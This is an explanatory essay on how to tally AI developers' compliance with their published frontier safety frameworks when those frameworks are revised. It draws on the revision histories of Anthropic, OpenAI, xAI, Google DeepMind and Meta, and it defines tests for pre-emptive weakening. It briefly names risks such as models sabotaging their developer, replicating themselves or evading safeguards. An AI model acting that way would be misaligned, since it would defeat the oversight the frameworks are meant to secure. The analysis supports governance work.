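# Counting weakened and removed AI safety commitments: which text should compliance be scored against?

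## Safety frameworks, their revisions and the tallies that score them

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish promises about how they will handle the dangers of those models, and each company can rewrite its own promises. Suppose that in January a developer publishes ten promises, including one that outside experts will test every new model before release. On 24 June the developer deletes that promise, and on 1 July it releases a model that no outsider has tested. A researcher who then checks the developer's conduct against its nine remaining promises finds that it kept them all and reports a score of 100%. The count is correct, but the score would be of little use to anyone who had relied on the January document.

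Whether the researcher should have used the January document, the June one or both depends partly on what kind of documents these are and how often they change.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The usual risks are that a model helps someone build biological or chemical weapons, helps attack computer systems on a large scale, or acts on its own in ways nobody intended. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023.

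Much of a safety framework is explanation, so a count should cover only its provisions, meaning its separately checkable commitments. Some provisions are easy to identify, such as the commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and to commission an outside review of the company's compliance roughly once a year. Other passages look like provisions but are not, or only partly are. Anthropic describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments", and it sets out recommendations for the whole industry that it expressly declines to follow alone. xAI's framework contains thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", and it is hard to see what conduct would violate that wording. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces the passage in *Common Elements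 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Many of the most important provisions are conditional commitments, which require something only once a stated condition is met, such as a model having a dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes this "if-then" structure in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Typically, the developer applies two thresholds in sequence. It first asks whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. If so, it asks whether the safeguards it has since added are good enough to continue training or release the model. For example, Meta's framework, as quoted by METR, commits the company to stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk.

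The Forum explains that this design is attractive because it deals with risks that have not yet appeared. A developer need not adopt heavy safeguards too early, and it knows in advance what it must do later. The drawback is that years may pass before anyone can see whether the developer keeps its promise. Until the condition is met, the commitment is untriggered, and the developer has neither kept nor broken it.

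OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards during the development of any model with capabilities it classes as Critical, whether or not the company plans to release the model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that designation. For the more than sixteen months in between, no model had triggered the requirement, and OpenAI could have revised it at any time without breaching it.

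### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023 on their own initiative. The practice became something like an industry norm in May 2024, when sixteen organisations at a summit in Seoul agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as companies from China, South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Each committed to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

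The commitments fall under three outcomes, which concern managing risk, accountability and transparency. Under the first, which is the most demanding, signatories are to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and state what they will do if a model crosses one. In the extreme case they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This commitment is conditional, and each company is also to write conditional commitments of its own.

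Signatories to the Seoul text also promise to adhere to their commitments and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing "their adherence to that framework". They may change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they disclose the changes and their reasons in public updates. The text therefore allows a signatory to rewrite its framework, but it does not specify which version "that framework" refers to once there are several.

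Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of the twenty as having published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. Six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing of the kind. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR's December 2025 list has the same twelve companies.

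These promises were voluntary at first and remained so in Seoul. California's Senate Bill 53, in the section that METR quotes, now requires large developers to write and publish a framework and also to "comply with" it, which makes adherence a legal duty for them as well as a matter of reputation.

### Versions up to December 2026

METR found that all twelve frameworks provide for their own revision. Anthropic's procedure is among the clearer ones. The chief executive and a designated officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company. Anthropic must then record the differences in a changelog and publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

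The table gives the versions and dates for five developers. Anthropic's dates are when each version took effect, and Anthropic (2026), last updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4 as the newest. OpenAI's dates are those printed on the documents, the first from OpenAI (2023) and the second from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow METR's lists of March and December 2025, so they would not include any revisions made in 2026.

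| Developer and framework | Versions | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0: 19 September 2023<br>2.0: 15 October 2024<br>2.1: 31 March 2025<br>2.2: 14 May 2025<br>3.0: 24 February 2026<br>3.1: 2 April 2026<br>3.2: 29 April 2026<br>3.3: 26 May 2026<br>3.4: 8 July 2026 | 3.4 current on 2 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta: 18 December 2023<br>Version 2: 15 April 2025 | Version 2 in use on 1 September 2026; rewrite announced 18 August 2026 |
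| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | First version and at least one update: by March 2025<br>3.0: by December 2025 | 3.0 listed in December 2025 |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | First version: by March 2025 | Listed in December 2025, no version number |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Draft: by March 2025<br>Version without the "draft" label: by December 2025 | Listed in December 2025, no version number |

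Anthropic's first version lasted almost thirteen months, whereas five versions took effect in the four and a half months from 24 February to 8 July 2026. The number of versions is a poor guide to how much changed, because version 3.0, which Anthropic describes as a comprehensive rewrite, counts the same as version 3.1, which it describes as mostly clarification.

OpenAI has replaced its framework once and is preparing to replace it again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the existing framework no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI announced the rewrite after concluding that Astra might belong at the Critical level, and two weeks before formally placing it there. A condition can therefore be met while the developer is redrafting the document that contains it, so a scorer needs to know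 which wording applied on which day. The timing does not show that the new text will be weaker, and in the same announcement OpenAI made a form of monitoring that adds roughly 20% extra computation mandatory for its most capable training runs.

A developer may also have more than one relevant document. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with Californian and European rules, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Anyone scoring OpenAI has to decide whether to count a promise that appears in only one of them.

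### What a tally does

A tally is any published count, score or grade of how far developers keep their commitments. However elaborate the result looks, the person who compiles it has to do four things: pick the provisions, pick the text in which to read them, judge whether the developer's conduct met each one, and divide. The quotient is the adherence rate:

adherence rate = provisions counted as kept ÷ provisions counted at all

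The first step involves judgement, as the "may utilize" example suggests. A scorer who counts only firm and specific promises will get a shorter list than one who also counts goals and statements of intent, and the two lists may give quite different rates for the same company.

Judging conduct is difficult because the developer holds most of the evidence. An outsider can see whether a company published a report on time, but usually only the company's own staff know whether it tested a model as thoroughly as it promised. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to be publicly transparent about implementation, but they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

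The adherence rate depends on which provisions the scorer includes in the denominator. Suppose a framework has twenty provisions, of which the developer has kept twelve and broken three, while five are untriggered. If the scorer leaves out the untriggered provisions, the rate is 12/15, or 80%. If they stay in the denominator but don't count as kept, it is 12/20, or 60%. Deleted provisions are harder to account for than untriggered ones, because they are no longer in the current text and drop out of the count unless the scorer checks an earlier version.

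### Scoring a text and scoring conduct

People who grade safety frameworks are often grading either how strong the text is or whether the developer did what the text requires, and the two results are easy to confuse.

METR's *Common Elements* belongs to the first kind. It records which of nine elements appear in each of the twelve frameworks. Nine of the frameworks contain conditions for halting a planned release, eight contain conditions for halting development, and all twelve contain some form of accountability. These counts cover only the text of the frameworks, so a company that ignored its own condition for halting development would still be counted among the eight. The counts also do not measure how demanding each element is, since a strict condition for halting and a loose one both register as present.

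Anthropic's review of its own conduct is a small example of the second kind, a comparison of conduct with text. In October 2024, when it replaced version 1.0 of its policy, the company reviewed its first year under the old text and found four places where it had fallen short of the letter of it. The review is still on the updates page of Anthropic (2026). The company had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It had replaced some of the test tasks that the policy specified, arguably without the policy update this required. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, though an outside reviewer might have found more shortfalls or weighed these differently.

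Scores for a framework's text and for a developer's adherence to it can move in opposite directions. A demanding framework gives a developer more ways to fail, so an ambitious company may score well on its text and badly on its conduct, while a company that promises very little can keep all its commitments. Similarly, if a developer deletes a condition for halting development that it was about to break, the text's score should fall when it is regraded, but the adherence rate will be higher than it would have been under the old text.

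Neither score measures whether the models are safe. Anthropic states this limit in its plan for an annual outside review, which is to cover procedural compliance and not "substantive outcomes".

### Three possible answers

A scorer who is measuring conduct, not the strength of the text, must still choose which version of the text to score against, as in the opening example. One option is the original text, meaning a provision's wording in an earlier version chosen as the baseline, usually the first version that contained it. Scored this way, the developer in the example kept nine promises out of ten and gets 90%. In a framework with a long history, the baseline will differ from one provision to another. For example, the original text of a promise that Anthropic first made in version 2.0 dates from October 2024, not September 2023.

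Alternatively, the scorer can use the version in force when the developer acted, which gives the 100% in the example. That version may differ from the one on the developer's website at the time of scoring. In its self-review, for example, Anthropic measured its late evaluations against version 1.0, which applied when it ran them, and recorded a shortfall. Version 2.0, published with the review, extended the interval from three months to six, so a scorer who applied it to the earlier evaluations would have found nothing late.

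The remaining option is to score against both texts. In the example, that would mean publishing both the 90% and 100% rates, or publishing one rate with a list of the provisions the developer had changed or deleted since the baseline.

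## When a revision is a pre-emptive weakening

The choice of text affects a score only where a developer has revised its framework, and developers do this for many reasons, some of them good. The revisions that distort a tally are pre-emptive weakenings, in which a developer lowers or deletes a requirement before it would have had to meet it, or before anyone would have seen it fail. A scorer can look for these by checking whether a change loosens a requirement, when it was made, and whether it makes a practical difference.

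### Direction, timing and bite

Under the direction test, a new text is weaker if it permits some conduct that the old text forbade. A reader can usually tell by comparing the two documents.

Timing depends on whether the change took effect before the provision fell due. A conditional commitment falls due when its condition occurs, and a promise about releases falls due at each release. A standing duty, such as protecting a model from theft, falls due every day, so a revision can excuse Tuesday's conduct even if it came too late to excuse Monday's.

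The bite test is whether the old text would have constrained what the developer went on to do. If a developer relaxes a rule and then carries on exactly as before, the weaker text has not yet affected its conduct.

Let O be the set of actions that the old text permits, N the set that the new text permits, and *a* what the developer did after the revision. The change is weaker in direction if N contains anything outside O, and it has bite if *a* is in N but outside O. Every change with bite is therefore weaker in direction, though a change can be weaker without having bite. If *a* is outside both sets, the developer has broken the new rule as well as the old one, and even a scorer who reads only the current text will record a breach.

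Deleting the promise of outside testing in the opening example meets all three criteria. The new text allowed releases without outside testing, the deletion came a week before the promise was next due, and the release would have broken the original promise. Real cases are harder to judge, mostly because outsiders seldom know exactly what the developer did.

The tests leave out motive because outsiders can rarely establish why a company changed a sentence, and because a well-justified weakening raises the adherence rate as much as a cynical one.

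### Other changes that resemble it

A developer can breach a commitment without revising it, by failing to meet a provision that is still in force. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, report that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. A model card describes a model's tests and limits, and xAI's framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

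Revisions that strengthen a policy are usually easy to recognise. For instance, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes.

A clarification does not change what conduct is permitted. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the risk levels "low" and "medium" from its framework, explaining in the changelog that they had played no operational part in its work. If so, the deletion was a clarification, because it removed no protection.

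An error correction repairs wording that failed to express what the developer evidently meant, such as a wrong date or a reference to a missing section. Scorers should keep this category narrow, because a developer can describe almost any weakening as the correction of a mistake. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic changed its rule on models able to replicate themselves and adapt without human help. Reaching that level had automatically triggered higher safety standards, but under the new rule it triggered only further evaluation and faster preparation, because Anthropic had come to believe that the capabilities it first described did not need the higher standard. Anthropic may well have been right, but the change was a weakening in direction, because the new text let it keep a model under lighter protection where the old text did not.

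The developer's own label for a revision is also a poor guide. In the same changelog, Anthropic lists the removal of a commitment under a heading that begins with the word "Clarified". The commitment was to protect models at its lower security level against distillation, in which an outsider trains a copycat model on the original's answers. Anthropic explains that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough for this to matter, but it still removed the commitment rather than clarifying it.

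Finally, a developer may move a provision to another document. This preserves the commitment only if the new document contains an equally strong provision, binds the same company and takes effect by the time the old provision lapses.

### Anthropic's version 2.2

Anthropic's 2025 policy required a package of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The package included a security standard for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed that standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

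The change is in a footnote about insiders, meaning employees who might steal the weights or help someone else steal them. The table compares the wording in Anthropic's version 2.1 with its replacement.

| | Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that controls must address | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
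| Meaning of "sophisticated" | No definition | Has standing access to systems that "process model weights", or could ask for it temporarily |

Anthropic described this on its updates page as a "minor revision, amending a footnote". The main text of both versions lists employees among the people the standard must protect against.

The revision still clearly narrows the standard. Suppose an engineer who works every day on machines that process the weights decides to sell a copy to a competitor. Version 2.1 excluded that engineer only if a foreign state was involved, although the word "most" gave Anthropic some leeway. Version 2.2 excludes the engineer because their access makes them count as sophisticated. The new definitions also overlap. An employee who has no access now but could request it is a basic risk under one definition and a sophisticated risk under the other.

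Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected publicly the day after the release. He guessed that the excluded group might be a large share of Anthropic's technical staff, since the policy does not explain what processing the weights means. The standard still covers organised criminals, but he doubted that the company could stop them if it no longer had to withstand insiders, because criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account.

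Anthropic said in the changelog of version 2.2 that neither of the dangers behind ASL-3 depends much on insider theft. The weapons danger arises when many people get an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the model's refusals generally, than through theft. It thought the danger from models that automate AI research was mainly that a model could sabotage the company from within. Greenblatt disagreed on both points, arguing that a thief might take a valuable model for some other purpose and it could then spread widely, and that a model that speeds up research is dangerous in the hands of a careless rival. He added that the ASL-3 standard has to suffice for every model up to the next threshold, including models far more capable than Claude Opus 4.

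That argument is about whether the weakening was justified. Greenblatt's more serious suspicion was that Anthropic might have been violating its own policy before it changed the footnote. The policy requires ASL-3 protections once Anthropic cannot show that a model is safely below the threshold, and Anthropic normally decides this before release. If the protections are not ready, it may use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Timing therefore depends on when Anthropic made its decision about the model, and bite depends on the state of its security. Outsiders know neither, which leaves the following possibilities.

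| Security in place | Anthropic decided before 14 May | Anthropic decided on or after 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| Met the old wording | Compliance; no bite at release | Compliance; no bite at release |
| Met only the new wording | Breach until 14 May, then pre-emptive weakening | Pre-emptive weakening without a breach |

Greenblatt feared the bottom-left case. His main evidence was the revision itself, since he saw little reason for a company to lower a standard it already met. But he also listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up, or it might have discovered a weakness late and used stopgaps until the revision. I would add only that a company can meet a standard today and expect to struggle with it next year.

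 In that case the revision would have had no bite when Claude Opus 4 came out, but could acquire it later.

The lateness of the change is weak evidence of bad faith. A developer often understands a risk best just before it has to act on it, and an honest company might conclude at that point that its old standard was too strict. But a company looking for an excuse would revise at the same time, and the public record would look the same. Late revisions also leave outsiders no time to object. Placing Anthropic in the table would require the date of the decision, the number of staff with access and a description of the security in place that May, all of which the company holds.

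### The promise to define ASL-4

A less prominent change from the same spring fits the definition better. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Claude Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company was applying ASL-3 protections to the model without having published a definition of ASL-4.

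An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. The company later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4, and that the current policy had no detailed evaluations of this kind.

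Anthropic had disclosed the change in the changelog entry for version 2.1. It said it had decided not to keep the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic may now develop an ASL-3 model without having defined the next set of tests, which the old text forbade, but it has a new duty of review. In the notation above, O and N each contain something the other lacks. A scorer should record the loss and the gain separately, since reviewing thresholds does not fulfil the old promise to define tests.

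The changelog entry came less than eight weeks before the release, and the October 2024 revision came earlier still. However, Obsolete describes the original duty as falling due before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, and the company may have begun training Claude Opus 4 before 31 March. The original duty would probably have constrained Anthropic, but this is not certain. Version 2.2 still left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update, but Anthropic announced that it had ruled out any need for ASL-4 protections, so it presumably had some tests in private. Whether those tests would have satisfied the 2023 promise depends on whether "define" meant define in public.

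### Weaker wording at xAI and Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on their written commitments. Two of the companies published new versions during this work, so the researchers could compare the old and new wording and record which scores fell.

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a new version in August, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) dates to 20 August. The draft committed xAI to having external red teams, outside experts who try to defeat a system's protections, test its safeguards. In the August version xAI says only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. Reading a document is a much smaller thing than testing a safeguard, so this provision disappeared even though the phrase "external red teams" survived. Elsewhere "would" became "may", and a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately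 became a statement that xAI may notify them. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores on outside verification of safeguards, outside replication of evaluations, external auditing, escalation of incidents and information sharing. On external auditing it ended with 10%, and overall with 16%.

These changes clearly weaken the commitments, because a company that says it "may" do something keeps its word whether or not it does it. Whether the weakening was pre-emptive is harder to judge. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which the August version omitted, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. xAI released Grok 4 in July. If the draft bound xAI at all, the company was already obliged to act on the exceeded thresholds before it removed them. The removal therefore came too late to be pre-emptive for Grok 4's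 release, where the question is whether xAI breached its draft, but it could still be pre-emptive for later models.

Google DeepMind's version 3.0, of 22 September 2025, is a mixed revision. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), announcing it for the company, called it the most comprehensive version yet and said that it expanded the range of risks. Stelling and colleagues agree about the breadth, since they found Google DeepMind to be the only company covering all four of the risk areas they looked for, including harmful manipulation. They also found five changes that lowered its scores:

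| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the safety case, the argument that a model's risk is acceptable | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Monitoring after release | Listed the evidence to use, such as misuse incidents and continued testing | General reference to monitoring |
| Threshold for accelerating AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example 2x, from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
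| Oversight | Named three internal councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | Allows comparison with competitors' risk in deployment decisions |

The safety-case change is a weakening under the direction test, because the company may now leave a safety case as it is. The research threshold is harder to classify. A model that made AI research three times as fast would clearly have crossed the old threshold, and Google DeepMind could now argue that it had not crossed the new one. But a critic could equally argue that making research one and a half times as fast crosses the new threshold, although it fell short of the old example. Vaguer wording doesn't necessarily permit more, but it makes a breach harder to prove, and in practice the company decides what the vague word means. It is therefore reasonable to mark the provision as less checkable without calling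 it weaker.

The change to oversight may have altered only the description, since the same three councils could be doing the same work under a general name. Stelling and colleagues make this point about all such comparisons. They say that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse, and that some changes may reflect a discovery that the original commitment was badly calibrated. They complain that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from retreat without a changelog and reasons. They contrast these revisions with Anthropic's version 3.0, which dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally but came with a long public explanation. A weakening that comes with an explanation is still a weakening, but it is easier to find and argue about.

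Their caution limits what a lower score can establish. The scores measure the text, so a lower score is good evidence that the wording became weaker, but no evidence that the change had a practical effect. Their comparison doesn't show that Google DeepMind stopped updating a safety case after September 2025, or that it was about to miss an update when it changed the verb.

### OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite

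OpenAI replaced its whole framework on 15 April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported mixed reactions. Some experts praised the clearer risk categories and the greater attention to models that replicate themselves or evade safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch newsletter, called it "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but said he was happy overall to see the update. Those two views are consistent, because a document can improve as a whole while losing a provision that mattered. A scorer therefore has to apply the tests to each provision separately.

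Adler complained that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow task, and it can bring out dangerous skills that the general model does not display. The 2025 text largely supports his complaint. OpenAI mentions fine-tuning as something its evaluators might do if it plans to release a model's weights. It adds in a footnote that when a model has already been found to be below the High threshold, versions OpenAI fine-tunes from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Both passages permit releases that a general requirement to test fine-tuned models would have forbidden.

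None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions that a test became conditional. The closest describes "more detail" about how the company draws out a model's full capabilities. OpenAI introduces the items as key changes and does not claim that the list is complete. For that reason, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, told readers not to rely on it as a changelog.

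Stelling and colleagues note a second omission from the changelog in a footnote. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk. The 2025 text replaces it with a periodic review of the categories, and the changelog does not mention the workstream. A periodic review partly serves the same purpose but does not require a standing effort, so this change is also toward a weaker commitment.

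Both changes applied to everything OpenAI did from 15 April onwards, so they could affect later releases, but it is less certain that they had any practical effect. To judge the fine-tuning change, a scorer would have to find out how OpenAI tested each later model, and a published report that omits a fine-tuned test does not prove that nobody ran one. To judge the workstream change, the scorer would need to know what OpenAI's staff were working on.

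OpenAI disclosed other reductions. It listed the decision to "deprioritize safety drills" in the changelog and explained that it preferred continuous testing of its safeguards. It also removed persuasion from the framework, which is the best test case for whether a provision has moved or disappeared. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Those measures restrict models and customers, but they do not commit OpenAI to measuring how persuasive a model is before releasing it, so they do not replace a commitment to track that capability. In May 2026, the subject returned as "harmful manipulation" in the contents of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Even if that document contains an equally strong provision, a scorer should treat conduct during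 the thirteen-month gap as unprotected.

A developer can also weaken a provision without changing what it requires, by raising the threshold that triggers it. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, worried that the High threshold for cybersecurity depends on a model "automating" attacks, whereas AI might greatly help human attackers well before that. If the new threshold is reached later than the old one, every safeguard attached to it takes effect later, and a scorer who compares only the safeguards will miss the weakening.

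### Revisions in 2026

The timing test gives a mixed result for OpenAI's rewrite, announced in August 2026. The April 2025 framework directs OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, but some Astra training continued under stricter security. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September under the existing framework, without having made the expected update.

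Astra therefore triggered the duty to halt or specify safeguards under the April 2025 wording. If OpenAI's rewrite softens that duty, the change will come too late to be pre-emptive for the company's conduct before the rewrite, and a scorer should ask whether the new security measures met a Critical standard. The framework does not define one, so the answer is uncertain. The rewrite could still be pre-emptive for later models, or for Critical capabilities in biology or AI research that no model has yet reached.

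Meta's 2026 revision is harder to assess. The previous version, 1.1, dates from 14 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies with the help of an expert panel, names Meta among five developers that published or updated fuller frameworks as US and European legal deadlines approached. It notes that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. According to the index, the panel counted Meta's provisions on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, among the industry's constructive attempts, but judged these attempts "entirely inadequate".

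Provisions on loss of control strengthen Meta's framework if the earlier version had nothing comparable, but they do not show how the other provisions changed. The provision to check is Meta's commitment to stop development at the critical risk threshold. In the text that Stelling and colleagues assessed, a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Meta could keep the commitment to stop word for word and still weaken it by reading or rewriting "uniquely" more strictly. An index grade would not show such a change. There is no basis for calling Meta's revision a pre-emptive weakening unless a comparison of the two wordings reveals one, but praise for the new material does not rule one out.

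## Scoring against the version in force

The argument for scoring a developer against the version in force runs as follows:

1. The published framework reserved the developer's power to revise it.
2. Readers had notice of that power.
3. The developer followed its announced procedure when it made the revision.
4. A promise that is subject to a known power of revision binds only in its revised form.
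5. Therefore only the current text binds the developer, and a scorer should use that text.

The first three steps are factual claims that a scorer can check for each company. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which is a principle about promises.

### Notice and procedure

All twelve frameworks METR studied provide for their own revision, so the first step holds across the industry. But the clauses METR reproduces would create different expectations. Microsoft warns that scientific advances may "remove the need for existing requirements". Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, says it may raise the threshold for its safeguards if evidence shows that more capable models are safe. Readers of those two documents know that a rule could become weaker. Amazon says it will update its framework to keep its protocols robust enough to uphold its commitment to safe models, so its readers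 would expect changes but have little reason to expect that a safeguard would be removed.

Companies' procedures for making changes also vary. Magic needs its board's approval and advice from outside experts before it raises a threshold, whereas xAI states only that it intends to publish updates. The third step is therefore easiest for the companies that promised least, because a company cannot violate a procedure it has not announced.

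Where a procedure exists, a scorer using this standard can catch a company that skips it. Anthropic, for example, replaced test tasks during its first year. The old list of tests was still in force until the company updated its policy, so a scorer should count the replacement as a breach.

People may also come away with a different understanding from the written notice. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that the company could always revise the document. But he concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he holds the company responsible for that impression.

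Even if all three factual steps hold, the fourth supports only the claim that a developer may amend a provision without breaking a commitment. It doesn't show that the developer did what it originally undertook to do. Similarly, a shop that reserves the right to change its opening hours breaks no promise when it starts closing at five, but it would be odd for the shop to advertise that it had kept to the hours it first posted.

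The conclusion also depends on what readers of the tally want to know. A regulator or an auditor usually wants to know whether the company obeyed its rules, so the version in force is the right text for them. Using that version also lets the developer know in advance what will count, and the scorer doesn't have to decide whether a sentence written in 2023 still has a counterpart in the current text. Someone who took a job at the company because of what it promised in 2023 may instead want to know whether it kept those promises.

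### The argument from learning

Developers wrote their first frameworks before their models had most of the capabilities the frameworks address. If those early rules were partly guesswork, a company that corrects them is behaving well and should not lose points for it in a tally.

Karnofsky gives examples from Anthropic, which activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a good deal of work that included a randomised controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky and the others who designed the first policies had expected tests to give a much clearer answer. He also worries that the policy's emphasis on protecting model weights drew effort away from ordinary security work that would have helped against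 many kinds of attack.

Keeping a rule that staff consider unreasonable also has drawbacks. Karnofsky says people start to satisfy its letter and neglect its purpose. He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the next level of dangerous capabilities, because the old policy would then have required the company to pause or slow down. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But this pressure matters to a scorer, because a conditional commitment looks untriggered as long as the developer finds that its condition has not been met. A very strict rule can therefore make the compliance record less reliable.

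Another reason to score against the version in force is that penalising revisions would encourage vagueness. A company that says it "may" do something will never need to weaken that provision. GovAI similarly argues that being honest about constraints is better, on balance, than keeping commitments a company won't follow, though it fears that other developers will treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

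The argument is persuasive when the developer has learned something about the danger. If further tests show that a capability is harmless, little is lost by dropping the safeguard against it. But Karnofsky also describes Anthropic learning how hard its promise would be to keep. The old policy implied that at the next capability levels the company would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. Its leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development or doing something about as burdensome. The danger could still be as great as Anthropic had supposed.

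Anthropic recognises this difference in version 3.0, where it says it will strive not to make the goals in its safety roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". A scorer who uses only the version in force cannot apply this distinction, because a valid revision replaces the old text whatever the reason for it.

### Clauses that allow a developer to depart from its safeguards

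A general power to revise sets no conditions on when the developer may use it. Some texts also contain narrower clauses that do, and a developer that relies on one of these is in a stronger position.

The Seoul commitments, as announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, allow signatories' approaches to meeting the three outcomes to evolve if they publish their reasons. The stated ground for this permission is "the evolving state of the science". On a natural reading, a company may change its methods but must still manage severe risks effectively. "Approaches" could also be read to include everything in the eight numbered paragraphs, one of which contains the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its thresholds, but this would let a signatory remove the most important commitment it made. Even on that reading, the stated ground would not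 cover a change made because of pressure from a competitor.

The duty to give reasons is easier to apply. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its workstream on new categories of risk without mentioning this in its changelog. Its own framework allowed the change, but unless OpenAI explained it elsewhere, the company arguably fell short of what it had agreed to in Seoul.

Anthropic's version 2 had a more specific clause, section 7.1.7, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It applied if another developer had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards", on the ground that it would be adding little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly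 in making the case for regulation to the US government.

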